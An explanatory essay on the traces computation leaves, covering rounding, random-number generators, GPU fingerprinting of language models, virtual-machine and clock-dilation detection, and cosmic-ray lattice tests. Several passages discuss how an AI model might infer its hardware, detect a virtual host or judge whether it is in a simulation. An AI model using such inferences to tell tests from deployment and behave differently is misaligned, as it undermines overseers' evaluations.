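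One could also round up or down at random, with probabilities that make the result correct on average. For the rule whose β is the golden ratio (about 1.618), random rounding at 24 digits made the error after 10,000 steps about 165 times smaller than ordinary rounding did. At 11 digits, it made the error about 2.4 times larger. The size of the trace therefore depends on details of the machine that an inhabitant could not know in advance.

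It is unclear how far these results extend to realistic simulations. *When Chaos Meets Computers*, which analyses the doubling map and a close relative, cautions that its results do not carry over directly to most chaotic systems. *Periodic orbits in chaotic systems simulated at low precision* (Klöwer, Coveney and colleagues, 2023) notes that with 64-bit numbers the cycles are typically so long that they hardly matter. According to *Numerical methods for Chaotic ODE* (2025), the length of the longest cycle grows roughly with the square root of the number of values available to the machine. For single precision that square root is about 33,000, the same order of magnitude as the 11,050 steps at β = 3/2.

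If the same rule of thumb holds for 64-bit numbers, a world with one variable would repeat after about two billion steps, and a world with two variables after more than four billion billion. A simulated world as rich as ours would in practice never repeat. Drifting averages are another symptom and can appear long before repetition does, but Ah-Weng and Coveney think the very large number of states in high-dimensional systems may help explain why low-precision weather and climate models have worked well.

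Peter Coveney, who worked on all three studies (2019, 2023 and 2026), draws a bolder conclusion in the Science Museum's *the problem with digital computers*, where he calls the behaviour of the real world "richer than any digital computer can capture". The studies compare computer arithmetic with the mathematics of continuous numbers. His conclusion also depends on the assumption that nature follows that mathematics, which none of the studies tests.

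An inhabitant of the world with β = 4/3 would still be better placed than one in the doubling world. It could measure β by watching single steps, calculate the long-run averages that an exact rule implies, and find that the observed averages differ by several per cent. It would then know that the smooth rule is incomplete, but it could still treat the rounding as part of its laws of physics.

### Generators that passed their tests

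A simulated world may also need chance events. Programs usually get these from a pseudorandom number generator, a fixed recipe that expands a short starting value, the seed, into a long sequence that looks random. The seed has a few hundred bits at most, according to *Entropy of pseudo-random-number generators* (Mertens and Bauke, 2004), while one simulation may use ten billion numbers or more. The sequence must therefore contain a great deal of structure, which raises the question of whether anything inside the simulation could reveal it.

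In 1992 the physicist Alan Ferrenberg was preparing to simulate the three-dimensional Ising model, a grid of atoms that each point up or down and tend to line up with their neighbours unless heat disturbs them. According to Science News' *The Bias of Random-Number Generators*, he first tried the program on the two-dimensional version, which has a known exact answer, and the program got it wrong. It came much closer with a different random-number generator, even though the replacement had well-known defects. Ferrenberg, Landau and Wong (1992), in *Monte Carlo simulations*, blamed subtle correlations in generators that had been considered high-quality.

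*Good Generators Give Wrong Answers* (James, 1993) describes how surprising this was. The older generators were mostly linear congruential generators, which multiply the last number by a constant and keep the remainder after a division. Successive pairs of their numbers, plotted as points in a square, fall into bands that are visible when a thin strip is magnified. The newer generators had no such bands and did much better in statistical tests. Yet two of them gave significantly wrong answers for the magnet, while a congruential generator gave the right ones.

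Vattulainen, Kankaala and colleagues had tested one of the failing generators, R250, and the congruential one in *Hidden Errors in Simulations and the Quality of Pseudorandom Numbers*. Neither showed any particular weakness in a range of statistical tests. A search for correlations between individual bits found none in R250 if it was started properly, while plots revealed a regular pattern in the congruential generator. Someone choosing between the two on this evidence would have picked R250, which failed in the simulation of the magnet.

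Mertens and Bauke traced the failure to the way the simulation uses its random numbers. Ferrenberg's program built clusters of aligned atoms and flipped each cluster as a whole. It added a candidate atom to the cluster if the next random number was below a threshold, and stopped when it had no candidates left. A cluster is therefore likely to end just after unusually many rejections, each caused by a high random number. These high values result from where the program stopped, not from a fault in the numbers themselves.

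R250, however, makes each new number from the ones 103 and 250 places back. It compares the two bit by bit, writing 0 where they agree and 1 where they differ. Suppose both earlier numbers come from the end of a cluster and each has a 60% chance of a leading 1. Their leading bits then differ in only 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 48% of cases, so the new number is slightly more likely to be low, and too many atoms join the next cluster. A congruential generator avoids the problem because multiplying by a large constant scrambles the bits and removes the bias.

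Ferrenberg's investigation is a small example of Duhem's problem, because the wrong answer could have come from the cluster method, a programming mistake or the generator. Comparing the result with the exact solution revealed the error, and changing only the generator identified its source. If the first run had been the three-dimensional one, there would have been no exact solution to check it against.

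Congruential generators have flaws of their own. *Dynamic critical behavior of the Swendsen--Wang Algorithm for the three-dimensional Ising model* used a related method and found errors that it traced to long-range correlations in a 48-bit generator. The errors were serious only when the side of the grid was a multiple of 64. The paper discarded the results for those grids, which had taken about nine and a half years of computing time. Whether a trace is visible can therefore depend on an incidental detail such as the size of the experiment.

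An AI could also see a trace where there is none. *Statistical Quality and Reproducibility of Pseudorandom Number Generators in Machine Learning technologies* (2025) reports that about 30% of sequences from PCG, a generator in the widely used NumPy software, fail at least one test in a large collection. But about 26% of perfectly random sequences would fail at least one test in a collection of 150 independent tests that each wrongly fail a random sequence once in 500 tries. The paper's results for the Mersenne Twister, another popular generator, are more convincing because every sequence fails the same two tests.

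### Randomness that no efficient test can expose

James remarked in 1993 that nobody had proved any generator random enough for every calculation. Cryptographers had by then come close, with proofs that depend on an assumption. In 1982 Manuel Blum and Silvio Micali proposed that a generator is good if nobody with a realistic amount of computing time can use part of its output to predict the next bit noticeably better than by guessing. In the same year Andrew Yao proposed that no efficient test should be able to tell the output from true randomness. This requirement sounds much stronger, but Yao showed that the two are equivalent.

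To state Yao's version, let *G* be a generator that expands a random seed *s* of *n* bits into a longer string, and let *r* be a truly random string of the same length as the output. A test *D* reads a string and answers 1 or 0. Its advantage is how differently it treats the two kinds of string:

advantage of *D* = | P(*D*(*G*(*s*)) = 1) − P(*D*(*r*) = 1) |

A test that ignores its input has an advantage of 0, and a perfect one would have an advantage close to 1. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*. The generator is pseudorandom in the cryptographic sense if the advantage of every efficient test eventually falls below 1/*n*, 1/*n*², 1/*n*³ and every higher power of 1/*n* as the seed gets longer. Such generators exist if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. The standard assumption of modern cryptography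 is that one-way functions exist.

The definition allows the test to use the recipe but not the seed. R250 fails at once, because a test can check whether each number is the right combination of the two earlier ones. The magnet simulation is also an efficient test if it is run on a string of numbers and outputs 1 when the energy is too far from the exact value. By definition, then, a cryptographic generator cannot make the simulation go wrong noticeably more often than true randomness does, which is the kind of guarantee physicists lacked in 1992.

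For a learner with limited computing power, the definition is a precise form of underdetermination. The two hypotheses make different predictions. A generator with a 128-bit seed can produce at most 2¹²⁸ different outputs, so the probability that a truly random string of 1,000 bits is one of them is at most 2⁻⁸⁷². A learner with unlimited time could try every seed and be practically certain of the answer, but at a billion billion seeds per second this would take about ten trillion years. The likelihood ratio is enormous, but the limited learner cannot calculate it, and any verdict it can reach is almost equally probable under both hypotheses.

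Quine's thesis leaves open the form of the rival theory, but here the rival is explicit, as are the tests that cannot expose it and the size of the difference they might still find. As Laudan and Leplin would expect, the generator need not stay undetected, since a faster algorithm or a leaked seed could expose it. The definition describes what happens as seeds get longer, so it does not by itself show that a particular generator with a 128-bit seed would pass these tests.

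If the chance events in a simulated world came from a generator of this kind, they would look random to any inhabitant with realistic computing power. Failing to find a pattern in them is therefore no evidence against a careful simulator, though it is some evidence against a careless one who used R250, if somebody has examined the right process. The guarantee covers only the numbers themselves, so a program can still leave traces in its rounding or running time.

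### Why the order of a sum matters

On paper, it makes no difference in which order one adds a list of numbers. On a machine that rounds after every addition, it does. Suppose the machine keeps three significant decimal digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4:

(100 + 0.4) + 0.4 → 100 + 0.4 → 100

100 + (0.4 + 0.4) → 100 + 0.8 → 101

In the first line, 100.4 rounds to 100 both times, so the small numbers disappear. In the second, they first add up to 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. The machine rounds correctly at every step in both lines. Floating-point addition is therefore not associative, which means that, unlike in exact addition, the grouping can change the result.

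Modern AI runs mostly on graphics processors, or GPUs, which split a long sum among many small units and combine the partial results. The split depends on the chip and the software. *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models* (Wimbauer, Möller and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that amounts to adding up 10,000 products of 0.02 and 0.005, for which the exact answer is 1. In single precision, an Nvidia A100 gave about 0.99999994 and an Nvidia H100 about 0.99999905.

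A language model carries out a huge number of such operations to compute a score for every token that could come next. The small differences accumulate, and many models run in 16-bit formats, where rounding is much coarser. The same token usually still scores highest, but the differences can change which one does when two are nearly tied. Wimbauer and colleagues asked the same model one yes-or-no question on three combinations of chip and software, and the probability of "Yes" was 38%, 50% and 56%.

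### Naming the hardware behind a language model

Companies that rent access to a language model usually cannot see what it runs on. A provider could charge for an expensive GPU and use a cheaper one, or run the model at lower numerical precision without telling them. In *Hardware and Software Platform Inference*, Zhang, Foerster and colleagues (2025) investigated whether a customer could find out from the model's outputs. They assumed the customer sees the numerical scores as well as the text, and trained a classifier on scores from systems whose hardware they knew.

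The method worked well with a copy of the model itself. In the simplest comparisons, such as between two types of GPU with everything else the same, the classifier was right every time. In a harder test, it had to choose among 18 combinations of three GPUs, two 16-bit number formats and three versions of the software for one part of the calculation. It was right 83.9% of the time, compared with 5.6% for guessing. It made no mistakes on the nine combinations with the coarser number format and was right 64% to 74% of the time on the other nine, probably because coarser rounding leaves larger differences between systems.

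The classifier did much worse when Zhang and colleagues tested it on language models it had not been trained on, where it only had to recognize which of four number formats a model was using. It was right between 22.7% and 60.3% of the time, depending on the models, while guessing would give 25%. The researchers did not report a similar test for identifying the GPUs behind language models. The drop makes sense, because a chip is identified by a small deviation from what the same model would have computed on another chip. Someone who does not know the model cannot tell which part of the output is the deviation.

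Wimbauer and colleagues used only the text of the replies, not the numerical scores. They compared 30 systems built from three types of GPU, four inference engines (the programs that run a model and handle requests) and six versions of the attention software, which relates the words of a text to one another. They first set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its next token, to zero, so that the model always chose the highest-scoring token. At this setting they identified every component correctly, though they acknowledge that the task then amounts to looking up a set of replies in a collection that already contains it.

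Identifying the type of GPU was harder when the replies included some randomness. Accuracy was 78% at a low sampling temperature and 58% to 59% at two higher ones, compared with 33% for guessing. If errors are spread evenly over the other two GPUs, an identification that is right 59% of the time has a likelihood ratio of about 3. This is evidence but far from proof, even though each identification combined 50 replies to every question.

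The method also relied on reference replies that matched the system under study. When the classifier learned from replies at one temperature and judged replies at another, its accuracy for GPUs was 34% to 42%, barely better than guessing. Accuracy was higher, at 68% to 97% depending on the model, when the replies differed instead in how many requests the system handled at once. Wimbauer and colleagues assumed that the investigator knows the model and its system prompt and can build each candidate system to collect reference replies. They say identification may not be possible for the private systems of companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

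A language model trying to identify its own hardware would ordinarily have much less evidence. Most of the text it reads comes from elsewhere. Its own earlier replies may contain a faint trace of its chip, but the model normally does not see its numerical scores, because the surrounding software picks a token and passes back only that. It also lacks replies that the same model gave to the same questions on other chips, so it cannot know which of its word choices would have been different there. If the model can run programs, it can examine how the machine running them rounds numbers, but that is often not the machine running the model. When a model correctly names its own GPU, it is far more likely to have read text that told it than to have inferred the answer from such traces.

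Even the investigators identified only a way of doing arithmetic, and inferred the hardware from that. Zhang and colleagues could not distinguish two Nvidia cards, the RTX 8000 and the RTX 2080 Ti, because the two produced the same results. More questions of the same kind would not have helped, because each answer would have been equally likely from either card (a likelihood ratio of 1). A machine that imitated another's roundings in the same order would also be indistinguishable from it by its results, although it might well be slower.

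## Virtual machines, clocks and what a host can hide

A virtual machine is a computer imitated by software running on another computer. Programs run in it much as they would on real hardware, and cloud companies use virtual machines to divide one physical computer among many customers. Engineers call the imitating software the monitor, or here the host, and whatever runs inside the virtual machine the guest. In 1974 the computer scientists Gerald Popek and Robert Goldberg proved that, under certain conditions, a monitor can make a guest behave as it would directly on the hardware, except for differences caused by timing or the resources available.

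### What a monitor has to get right

Popek and Goldberg required three things of a monitor. Equivalence means a program behaves as it would without the monitor. Efficiency means harmless instructions run directly on the processor. This rules out emulators, which execute every guest instruction in software. Resource control means no program can reach memory the monitor has not allotted to it, or change its allotment without the monitor intervening.

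Popek and Goldberg's theorem is about processors with two modes. The operating system runs in supervisor mode, where every instruction is available, and ordinary programs run in user mode. Some instructions work in supervisor mode but trap in user mode, meaning the processor saves its state and hands control to a routine fixed in advance. Popek and Goldberg called these instructions privileged. They called an instruction sensitive if it changes the mode or the memory allotment, or if its result depends on the mode or the program's location in memory. According to the theorem, engineers can build a monitor for a conventional computer of the period if every sensitive instruction is also privileged.

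In the proof, such a monitor runs everything in the virtual machine in user mode, including the guest's operating system. An instruction that isn't sensitive has the same effect there as anywhere else, so the processor executes it directly. A sensitive instruction traps to the monitor, which computes what the bare machine would have done and gives the guest that result. This method can fail if even one sensitive instruction doesn't trap. The PDP-10, a computer of the time, had such an instruction, used for returning to user mode. The monitor would not have gained control when the guest's operating system used it, so its record of the guest's mode would have been wrong.

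*The Virtualization Theorem Ignored for Three Decades*, a university blog post, calls this perhaps the most important result in computer science that people have persistently ignored.

### The two exceptions

Popek and Goldberg allowed two ways in which a guest might behave differently. One is a shortage of resources. The monitor takes up memory, so it may have to refuse a request that the bare machine would have granted. They therefore compared the virtual machine with a smaller real one. A guest that runs short of memory can conclude from this that its computer is small, but not that it is virtual.

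The other exception is timing, which has no such remedy. The monitor may need many instructions to imitate one of the guest's, so some sequences take longer than they would on the bare machine. The proof allows for this by comparing the two machines only when they halt. The virtual machine must stop in the state that corresponds to the real machine's final state, but it can take any number of steps to get there. The mathematical model also leaves out input and output devices and interrupts, so a program in it has no clock.

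Timing is therefore a natural way to look for a monitor. But a program needs some kind of clock to measure a duration, and in a virtual machine the monitor can control what the clock shows. A clock reading there is more like a report from the host than independent evidence of elapsed time. Most host operators have good reason to keep their guests' clocks accurate, because wrong clocks break ordinary software, but an operator who wants to mislead a guest about time is well placed to do so.

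Popek and Goldberg also proved that a monitor that doesn't depend on timing can run inside a copy of itself, and that the nesting can continue until memory runs out. A guest that correctly inferred the presence of a monitor would thus have learned about only one layer, because the machine below it could be virtual too.

### Ten seconds outside, one second inside

In *To Infinity and Beyond*, Gupta, Yocum and colleagues (2006) wanted to test network software on connections faster than any they owned, so they modified the virtual machine monitor Xen to slow the guest's clock. With a dilation factor of 10, the guest's clock advances one second for every ten seconds outside. The network link still runs at its normal speed, so a link that carries 1 gigabit per second delivers 10 gigabits in those ten seconds, and the guest measures 10 gigabits per second.

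Everything else seems to speed up too. The processor seems ten times faster, but the researchers could cancel this by giving the guest only a tenth of the processor's time. A round trip of 10 milliseconds seems to take 1 millisecond, so they lengthened the real delays to compensate. In one test, they gave a guest with a dilation factor of 100 a link with a bandwidth of 1 megabit per second and a delay of 1 second. To the guest, this should look like 100 megabits per second with a delay of 10 milliseconds. The average gap between the packets it sent was 0.448 milliseconds by its own clock, compared with 0.458 milliseconds for an undilated guest on a link that really had those properties.

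They could also disguise old hardware. They slowed a 500-megahertz computer to an effective 50 megahertz, gave it a 10-megabit connection and set the dilation factor to 50. It averaged 9.25 megabits per second on each of 50 simultaneous transfers. An undilated 2.6-gigahertz computer with a 500-megabit connection averaged 9.39. The difference is much smaller than the variation among the transfers.

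To see what such a guest could learn without an outside clock, suppose that a process takes *T* seconds and the guest's clock ticks every *P* seconds. The guest counts *T*/*P* ticks. If the host stretches both by a factor *S*, the count stays the same:

*ST* / *SP* = *T* / *P*

A perfectly dilated slow machine and an undilated fast one therefore produce identical readings. The likelihood ratio between them is 1, so measuring more carefully cannot help the guest tell them apart. The guest can measure how long one event lasts relative to another, but not how long either lasts by an outside clock.

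Actual dilation is imperfect, because some steps happen where the researchers did not adjust the time, such as inside the monitor itself. Let *R* be the delay of the link as the guest should see it, and *δ* the part of the round trip that nobody has stretched. The guest should measure *R* + *δ*. Outside, the trip takes *SR* + *δ*, which the guest's clock shows as *R* + *δ*/*S*. Compared with perfect dilation, the error is:

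(1 − 1/*S*) · *δ* / (*R* + *δ*)

With a delay of 80 milliseconds, a dilation factor of 10 and, say, 0.1 milliseconds unstretched, the trip looks about 0.1% too short. To infer anything from this, the guest would have to know the correct delay to about one part in a thousand, and a slightly shorter route through the network would explain the discrepancy just as well.

Commercial virtual machines have not been perfectly indistinguishable from hardware, and Gupta and colleagues note that Xen gave up perfect imitation to gain speed.

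An outside clock would settle the matter, but the guest can reach one only through the host. If a time server digitally signed its messages, the host couldn't alter them, but it could still delay or discard them. The guest's general knowledge could also serve as a crude outside clock. Gupta and colleagues simulated networks of up to 100 gigabits per second with equipment limited to 1 gigabit, and a guest that knew what networks could do in 2006 might have found such speeds suspicious. This inference depends on the guest knowing what is normal. The Claude model that read fast replies as a sign of simulation in 2026 evidently lacked that knowledge.

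### Telling computers apart by their clocks

Timing has revealed hardware when the observer had a separate clock. Computer clocks run slightly fast or slow because of small differences in manufacture. If a clock shows *C*(*t*) at true time *t*, its offset and its skew are:

offset(*t*) = *C*(*t*) − *t*

skew = the rate at which the offset changes

Engineers express clock skew in parts per million. A skew of one part per million adds up to about 0.09 seconds a day, which a computer's owner would hardly notice.

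*Remote Physical Device Fingerprinting* (Kohno, Broido and Claffy, 2005) showed that an observer could measure this drift over the internet. Many computers attach a time to the messages they send, so the observer can compare those times with its own clock and track how the gap grows. Variable network delays make individual readings imprecise, but the trend becomes clear over many messages. The researchers measured one laptop's skew from homes, offices and a campus on both coasts of North America, over wired, wireless and dial-up connections, and their estimates differed by at most 0.67 parts per million.

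They next tested whether computers of the same model differ, by following 69 seemingly identical PCs in a university computer room for 38 days. Each machine's skew stayed roughly constant, and different machines could have detectably different skews, so at least some of the variation came from the individual machine. From separate recordings of internet traffic, they estimated that skew provides about six bits of information about a computer, enough to distinguish roughly 64 equally common groups. Two recordings are then about 64 times as likely to match if they come from the same computer as if they come from unrelated ones. A match is useful evidence when there are only a few candidates, but among a thousand computers, about 16 would match by chance. *On Reliability of Clock-skew-based Remote Computer Identification* later concluded that the spread of skews in real networks makes precise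 identification hard or even impossible.

Kohno and colleagues also applied the method to a program that posed as 200 separate computers, half running Linux and half Windows. The program gave all 200 the same clock, so the readings showed with overwhelming probability that a single machine was answering for all of them.

The observer in these experiments was outside the observed machine and had a clock that the machine did not control. A computer that compares its clock with itself finds an offset of zero however badly the clock drifts. With two clocks, it can measure the difference between them but cannot determine which one is wrong. The researchers had a milder version of this problem, because the clocks that timed some of their traffic recordings were not set to true time. This did not affect their comparisons between computers, because a constant error in the observer's clock shifts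 every estimate by the same amount. A guest in a virtual machine has a harder problem, because the host may control both of the clocks it compares.

### What the spread of running times shows

van Valkenhoef, Schuman and colleagues (2026), in *Distributional signatures of computation*, propose to use running times for a different purpose. They want to infer how a system computes, even if nobody can look inside it, from the way its times vary when it repeats a task. A procedure with a fixed number of steps always takes equally long. A search that goes through a list in order, with the target at a random place, is equally likely to stop at any point. A process that gathers evidence until it has enough typically produces many short times and a tail of long ones. Two of these systems could have the same average time and still differ in the shape of the distribution.

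They have demonstrated this on one task so far. They asked 94 people to find a black and white face of 7 by 7 pixels in a field of random black and white pixels, and varied the field from 400 pixels to nearly 320,000. Three computer models searched too. One sampled places at random, another always sampled the place where the target seemed most likely to be, and the third moved a limited field of view around the picture and checked promising places a second time. Average search time grew roughly in proportion to the size of the field for the people and all three models, so the averages could not show which model searched most like a person. But the distributions of search times had different shapes, and the third model's was closest to the human one.

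This result concerns search methods, and we can't yet infer anything about hardware from it. The researchers counted the models' time in steps, so the speed of the chip could not affect the outcome. They hope to extend the approach to quantum computers, brain-like chips and large AI systems, but have not tested it there. They also warn that different mechanisms can produce similar distributions and that one system may combine several.

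Models measure time in steps rather than seconds, so van Valkenhoef and colleagues scaled each model's times by the factor that best fitted a given person and compared only the shapes. If a host slowed a guest's clock uniformly, the result of such a comparison would not change. But a host could also add a different delay to each reply, and by choosing the delays it could produce almost any shape.

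### Language models and elapsed time

All of this assumes a learner that can read a clock. A language model by itself receives tokens, and a token doesn't show how long it took to produce. Garikaparthi (2026), in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, asked four models how long they would need for each of 68 tasks and then timed them. GPT-5's typical estimate was about six times the actual time, and GPT-4o's was nearly four times. The estimates of two smaller open models had no significant relation to the actual times. Estimates made after the tasks were not much better. GPT-4o estimated 42 seconds for tasks that had taken about 8. When the task with the harder-sounding label was the quicker of two, GPT-5 chose correctly in only 2 of 11 cases, apparently because it judged by how difficult the tasks sounded.

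Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World*, reached a more favourable conclusion. They suggest that models use the length of a text as a stand-in for time:

elapsed time = number of tokens × seconds per token

Researchers showed six models pairs of replies and asked which had taken longer to generate. Without timestamps, the models were right 67% to 92% of the time, which the researchers interpret as some awareness of time passing. But the instructions stated that one model had written both replies at a constant speed, so anyone could answer by picking the longer text. The result shows that the models can reason about durations, not that they perceive them. A model can see the number of tokens, but to learn about its substrate it would need the seconds per token, which depend on the hardware and how busy it is.

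In some trials of the same experiment, Wang and colleagues added timestamps indicating that the longer reply had taken less time, and counted the timestamps as correct. The two smallest models were right only 27% and 48% of the time, while two models trained to reason at length were right 98% and 99% of the time. But a model that relies on timestamps would get durations wrong in a virtual machine with a slowed clock.

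Newer systems handle time much better, because they work as agents with tools and can look at a clock. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) asked Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra how long they had spent on each of 23 tasks they had just finished. When Sol could see the record of its session, its estimates were typically off by a factor of only 1.07. When timestamps and other signs of time were removed from the record, the factor rose to 5.4 for Sol and to about 2.6 for the other two. The agents had evidently been reading the time off their own records. Some of the loss of accuracy may have come from the removal of the models' hidden reasoning in the same condition, since that reasoning held much of the evidence of how much work they had done. Most of Sol's and Astra's error came from short question-and-answer tasks, where thinking is nearly all of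 the work. Without those tasks the factors were between 1.4 and 2.0, so an agent can still make a rough guess from the visible work.

In one run, the researchers asked Fable to work on a chemistry question for 75 seconds. It thought for ten minutes before it checked the time to, as it wrote, "pace this against the 1.25-minute window", and it answered after 15 minutes. Astra finished within 5% of the requested duration in 63% of its runs, compared with 4% for Fable. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko do not treat this as evidence of an internal clock, since every agent had some way of checking the time.

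Agents also tend to accept the time they are given. In *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?* (2026), a user returned to a conversation after a long break. When the user's message did not mention the date, four agents that reason before answering called a clock tool in 157 of 168 replies. When the message included the time, they called it in only 30 of 168. It is sensible not to look up what somebody has just stated, but this means whoever writes the prompt can usually set the date the agent uses. *ChronoState* (2026) describes a more direct method, in which the surrounding system gives a language model the elapsed time through a hidden channel outside the prompt.

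A model with an accurate clock could infer something about its hardware. Garikaparthi gives the example of 200 tokens of code, which might take 4 seconds on an A100 graphics processor, 8 seconds through a commercial service and 20 seconds on a consumer card. The number of other users would blur these differences, as would the faster and slower modes some companies now sell for the same model. If the host slowed the clock fivefold, the 20 seconds on the consumer card would read as 4, and the model could easily conclude that it was running on an A100.

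## The search for a space-time lattice in cosmic rays

In 2012, three physicists worked out what traces a computer might leave if it ran our own universe. Beane, Davoudi and Savage (2012), in *Constraints on the Universe as a Numerical Simulation*, began with simulations that physicists already run. The equations of the strong force, which holds atomic nuclei together, are too hard to solve with pencil and paper, so physicists use supercomputers. They replace continuous space and time with a grid of points, called a lattice, and calculate the force only there. The simulations that Beane and colleagues surveyed covered regions 2.4 to 5.8 femtometres wide, about the size of an atomic nucleus, with points 0.045 to 0.18 femtometres apart. (A femtometre is 10⁻¹⁵ metres.)

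They reasoned that, with enough computing power, such simulations could grow to include molecules, cells and people. They then asked what the inhabitants would observe, and whether we observe it.

### How a grid changes the energy of a wave

In quantum physics every particle is also a wave, and a shorter wavelength means a larger momentum *p*. For a particle without mass in continuous space, in units where the speed of light is 1, the energy *E* follows from the three components of its momentum:

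*E*² = *pₓ*² + *p_y*² + *p_z*²

The squares come from the curvature of the wave, meaning how sharply it bends at each place. A program with a grid can't look at a single place, so it compares each point with its neighbours at a distance *b*. For a wave along one axis, this comparison gives 4 sin²(*pb*/2)/*b*² instead of *p*². Adding up the three directions gives the rule for the simplest field on a lattice:

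(*Eb*)² = Σ 4 sin²(*pᵢb*/2), summed over *i* = *x*, *y*, *z*

Beane and colleagues used a version in which time also advances in steps, which changes the numbers somewhat but not the principle. If a wave is much longer than the grid spacing, the sine of *pᵢb*/2 is almost equal to *pᵢb*/2 and the ordinary rule returns. The difference becomes noticeable at |*p*|*b* = 1, when the wavelength is about six spacings:

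| Direction of travel | *Eb* at \|*p*\|*b* = 1 | Speed at \|*p*\|*b* = 1 (light = 1) | Largest possible *Eb* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along a grid axis | 0.959 | 0.878 | 2 |
| Along the cube's diagonal | 0.986 | 0.959 | 3.46 |
| Continuous space | 1 | 1 | no limit |

The diagonal does better because the momentum there divides equally among three axes, and the sine distorts three small components less than one large one. For fairly long waves the rule is approximately:

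*E*² ≈ |*p*|² − (*b*²/12)(*pₓ*⁴ + *p_y*⁴ + *p_z*⁴)

The first term is the same in all directions, but the sum of fourth powers is three times as large along an axis as along a diagonal. The energy also has a maximum. The shortest wave possible on a grid alternates in sign from one point to the next, so no component of the momentum can exceed π/*b*.

All this conflicts with Lorentz invariance, the principle in special relativity that the laws of nature are the same for all observers moving at constant velocity.

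### The bound and the pattern

Cosmic rays are protons and heavier atomic nuclei that reach Earth from space, and they include the most energetic particles anyone has observed. In 1966 Kenneth Greisen, and independently Georgiy Zatsepin and Vadim Kuzmin, predicted an upper limit on their energies. A sufficiently energetic proton collides with photons of the cosmic microwave background, the faint radiation left over from the early universe. Each collision briefly creates a heavier particle and takes energy from the proton, so few protons should arrive from far away with energies above the limit, and observers do see a steep drop in the number of cosmic rays there.

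A grid with spacing *b* would impose its own ceiling on cosmic-ray energies, at roughly 1/*b*. Since that ceiling can't be lower than the energies we observe, Beane and colleagues concluded that 1/*b* must be at least about 10¹¹ GeV, so the spacing can be at most about 10⁻²⁷ metres. A GeV is a billion electronvolts (eV), roughly the energy in a proton's mass. Two other tests gave much weaker bounds on 1/*b*. The magnetism of the muon, a heavy relative of the electron, gave about 4 × 10⁷ GeV, and comparing two measurements of the strength of electromagnetism gave about 4 × 10⁸ GeV.

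The cosmic-ray bound is only an order-of-magnitude estimate. Beane and colleagues put the predicted limit at about 6 × 10²⁰ eV, roughly ten times the standard figure of about 5 × 10¹⁹ eV. Using the standard figure changes the bound little, because 1/*b* depends on the energies that rays actually reach. The Telescope Array in Utah has recorded 19 events above 10²⁰ eV, or 10¹¹ GeV (Kim, 2026, *Recent Findings from the Telescope Array Experiment*).

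If the grid itself caused the drop, the most energetic rays would travel diagonally through it. The University of Washington's announcement of the work explained that the energy limit is highest along the diagonals. On the sky, the rays would favour eight directions arranged like the corners of a cube. With a finer grid, collisions would end the spectrum first and mostly hide this pattern. A faint trace would remain, because the photon energy needed for a collision would still vary with direction, by a fraction of about (*b*|*p*|)².

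Beane and colleagues considered this dependence on direction a better sign of a grid than an anomaly in the muon's magnetism, which has many other possible explanations. They acknowledged that an unknown field pointing one way throughout space could also cause a dependence on direction. But such a field would single out one direction, while a cubic grid has three equivalent axes at right angles.

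### What the test assumes

The argument depends on many additional assumptions about the simulators. They must use something like an ordinary computer and a rigid cubic grid that is at rest relative to the microwave background. Their methods must have developed roughly as ours did, which presupposes that their physics resembles ours. They must have found ways to put gravity and the weak nuclear force on a grid, which nobody had managed in 2012. Their program must also be an early one that uses the method that needs the least computation, without the corrections that physicists now routinely add to reduce the effects of the grid.

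Beane and colleagues thought that only the earliest simulations would lack such corrections. This matters a great deal for the bound from the muon but less for the bound from cosmic rays, because they expected the energy ceiling to remain even with the corrections.

A more awkward assumption is that a proton, which is made of smaller particles, obeys the same formula as a particle without parts. The formula can't hold for all composite objects. If 1/*b* were 10¹¹ GeV, no component of an object's momentum could exceed about 3 × 10²⁰ eV, but a flying mosquito has several times that. The limit must therefore apply to the constituents. Each constituent has only a fraction of a proton's energy, and a much smaller fraction of the energy of an iron nucleus, which contains 56 protons and neutrons. So the true bound from cosmic rays is probably weaker than 10¹¹ GeV, perhaps by a factor of several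 if the rays are protons and several hundred if they are iron.

A search that finds no cubic pattern rules out only grids of roughly this type with spacing larger than the bound. The largest spacing the bound allows is about a hundred million times the Planck length, 1.6 × 10⁻³⁵ metres, the scale at which many physicists expect ordinary ideas of space to fail. A grid of another shape would leave a different pattern, and a program that stored the world in some other way might leave none.

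The simulators have a reason to prefer a coarse grid. In the strong-force simulations, the amount of computation grows roughly as 1/*b*⁶, so halving the spacing *b* takes 64 times as much. Refining a grid from 10⁻²⁷ metres to the Planck length would multiply the computation by about 10⁴⁸. But we know nothing about the simulators' computing resources, so we can't say how probable a visible grid is. For example, if one simulator in a hundred would use a visible grid, then finding none lowers the odds that we are in a simulation by 1%. Finding a cubic pattern would be much stronger evidence, since programmers have an obvious reason to use cubic grids and we know of no reason for one to occur in nature.

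### Timing the light of an explosion

On the simplest kind of lattice, short waves travel more slowly than long ones. Explosions in distant galaxies can be used to test for this when they release light of many energies at nearly the same time, because even a tiny difference in speed adds up over the distance.

On October 9, 2022, the LHAASO observatory in China recorded GRB 221009A, the brightest gamma-ray burst ever seen. The light had travelled for about two billion years. If 1/*b* were 10¹¹ GeV, a photon of 7,000 GeV travelling along a grid axis would arrive about 40 seconds later than a low-energy one, ignoring the expansion of the universe. The delay would be about 13 seconds along a diagonal.

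Physicists usually state the results of such tests without reference to a grid. They write the speed of a photon with energy *E* as

*v* ≈ *c* [1 − ((*n* + 1)/2) · (*E*/*E*_QG,ₙ)ⁿ]

where *n* is 1 if the slowing grows in proportion to the energy and 2 if it grows with its square. A larger *E*_QG means a smaller effect. The LHAASO Collaboration (2024), in *Stringent Tests of Lorentz Invariance Violation from LHAASO Observations of GRB 221009A*, found that *E*_QG must exceed 10 times the Planck energy (about 10¹⁹ GeV) for *n* = 1, and 6 × 10⁻⁸ times the Planck energy for *n* = 2.

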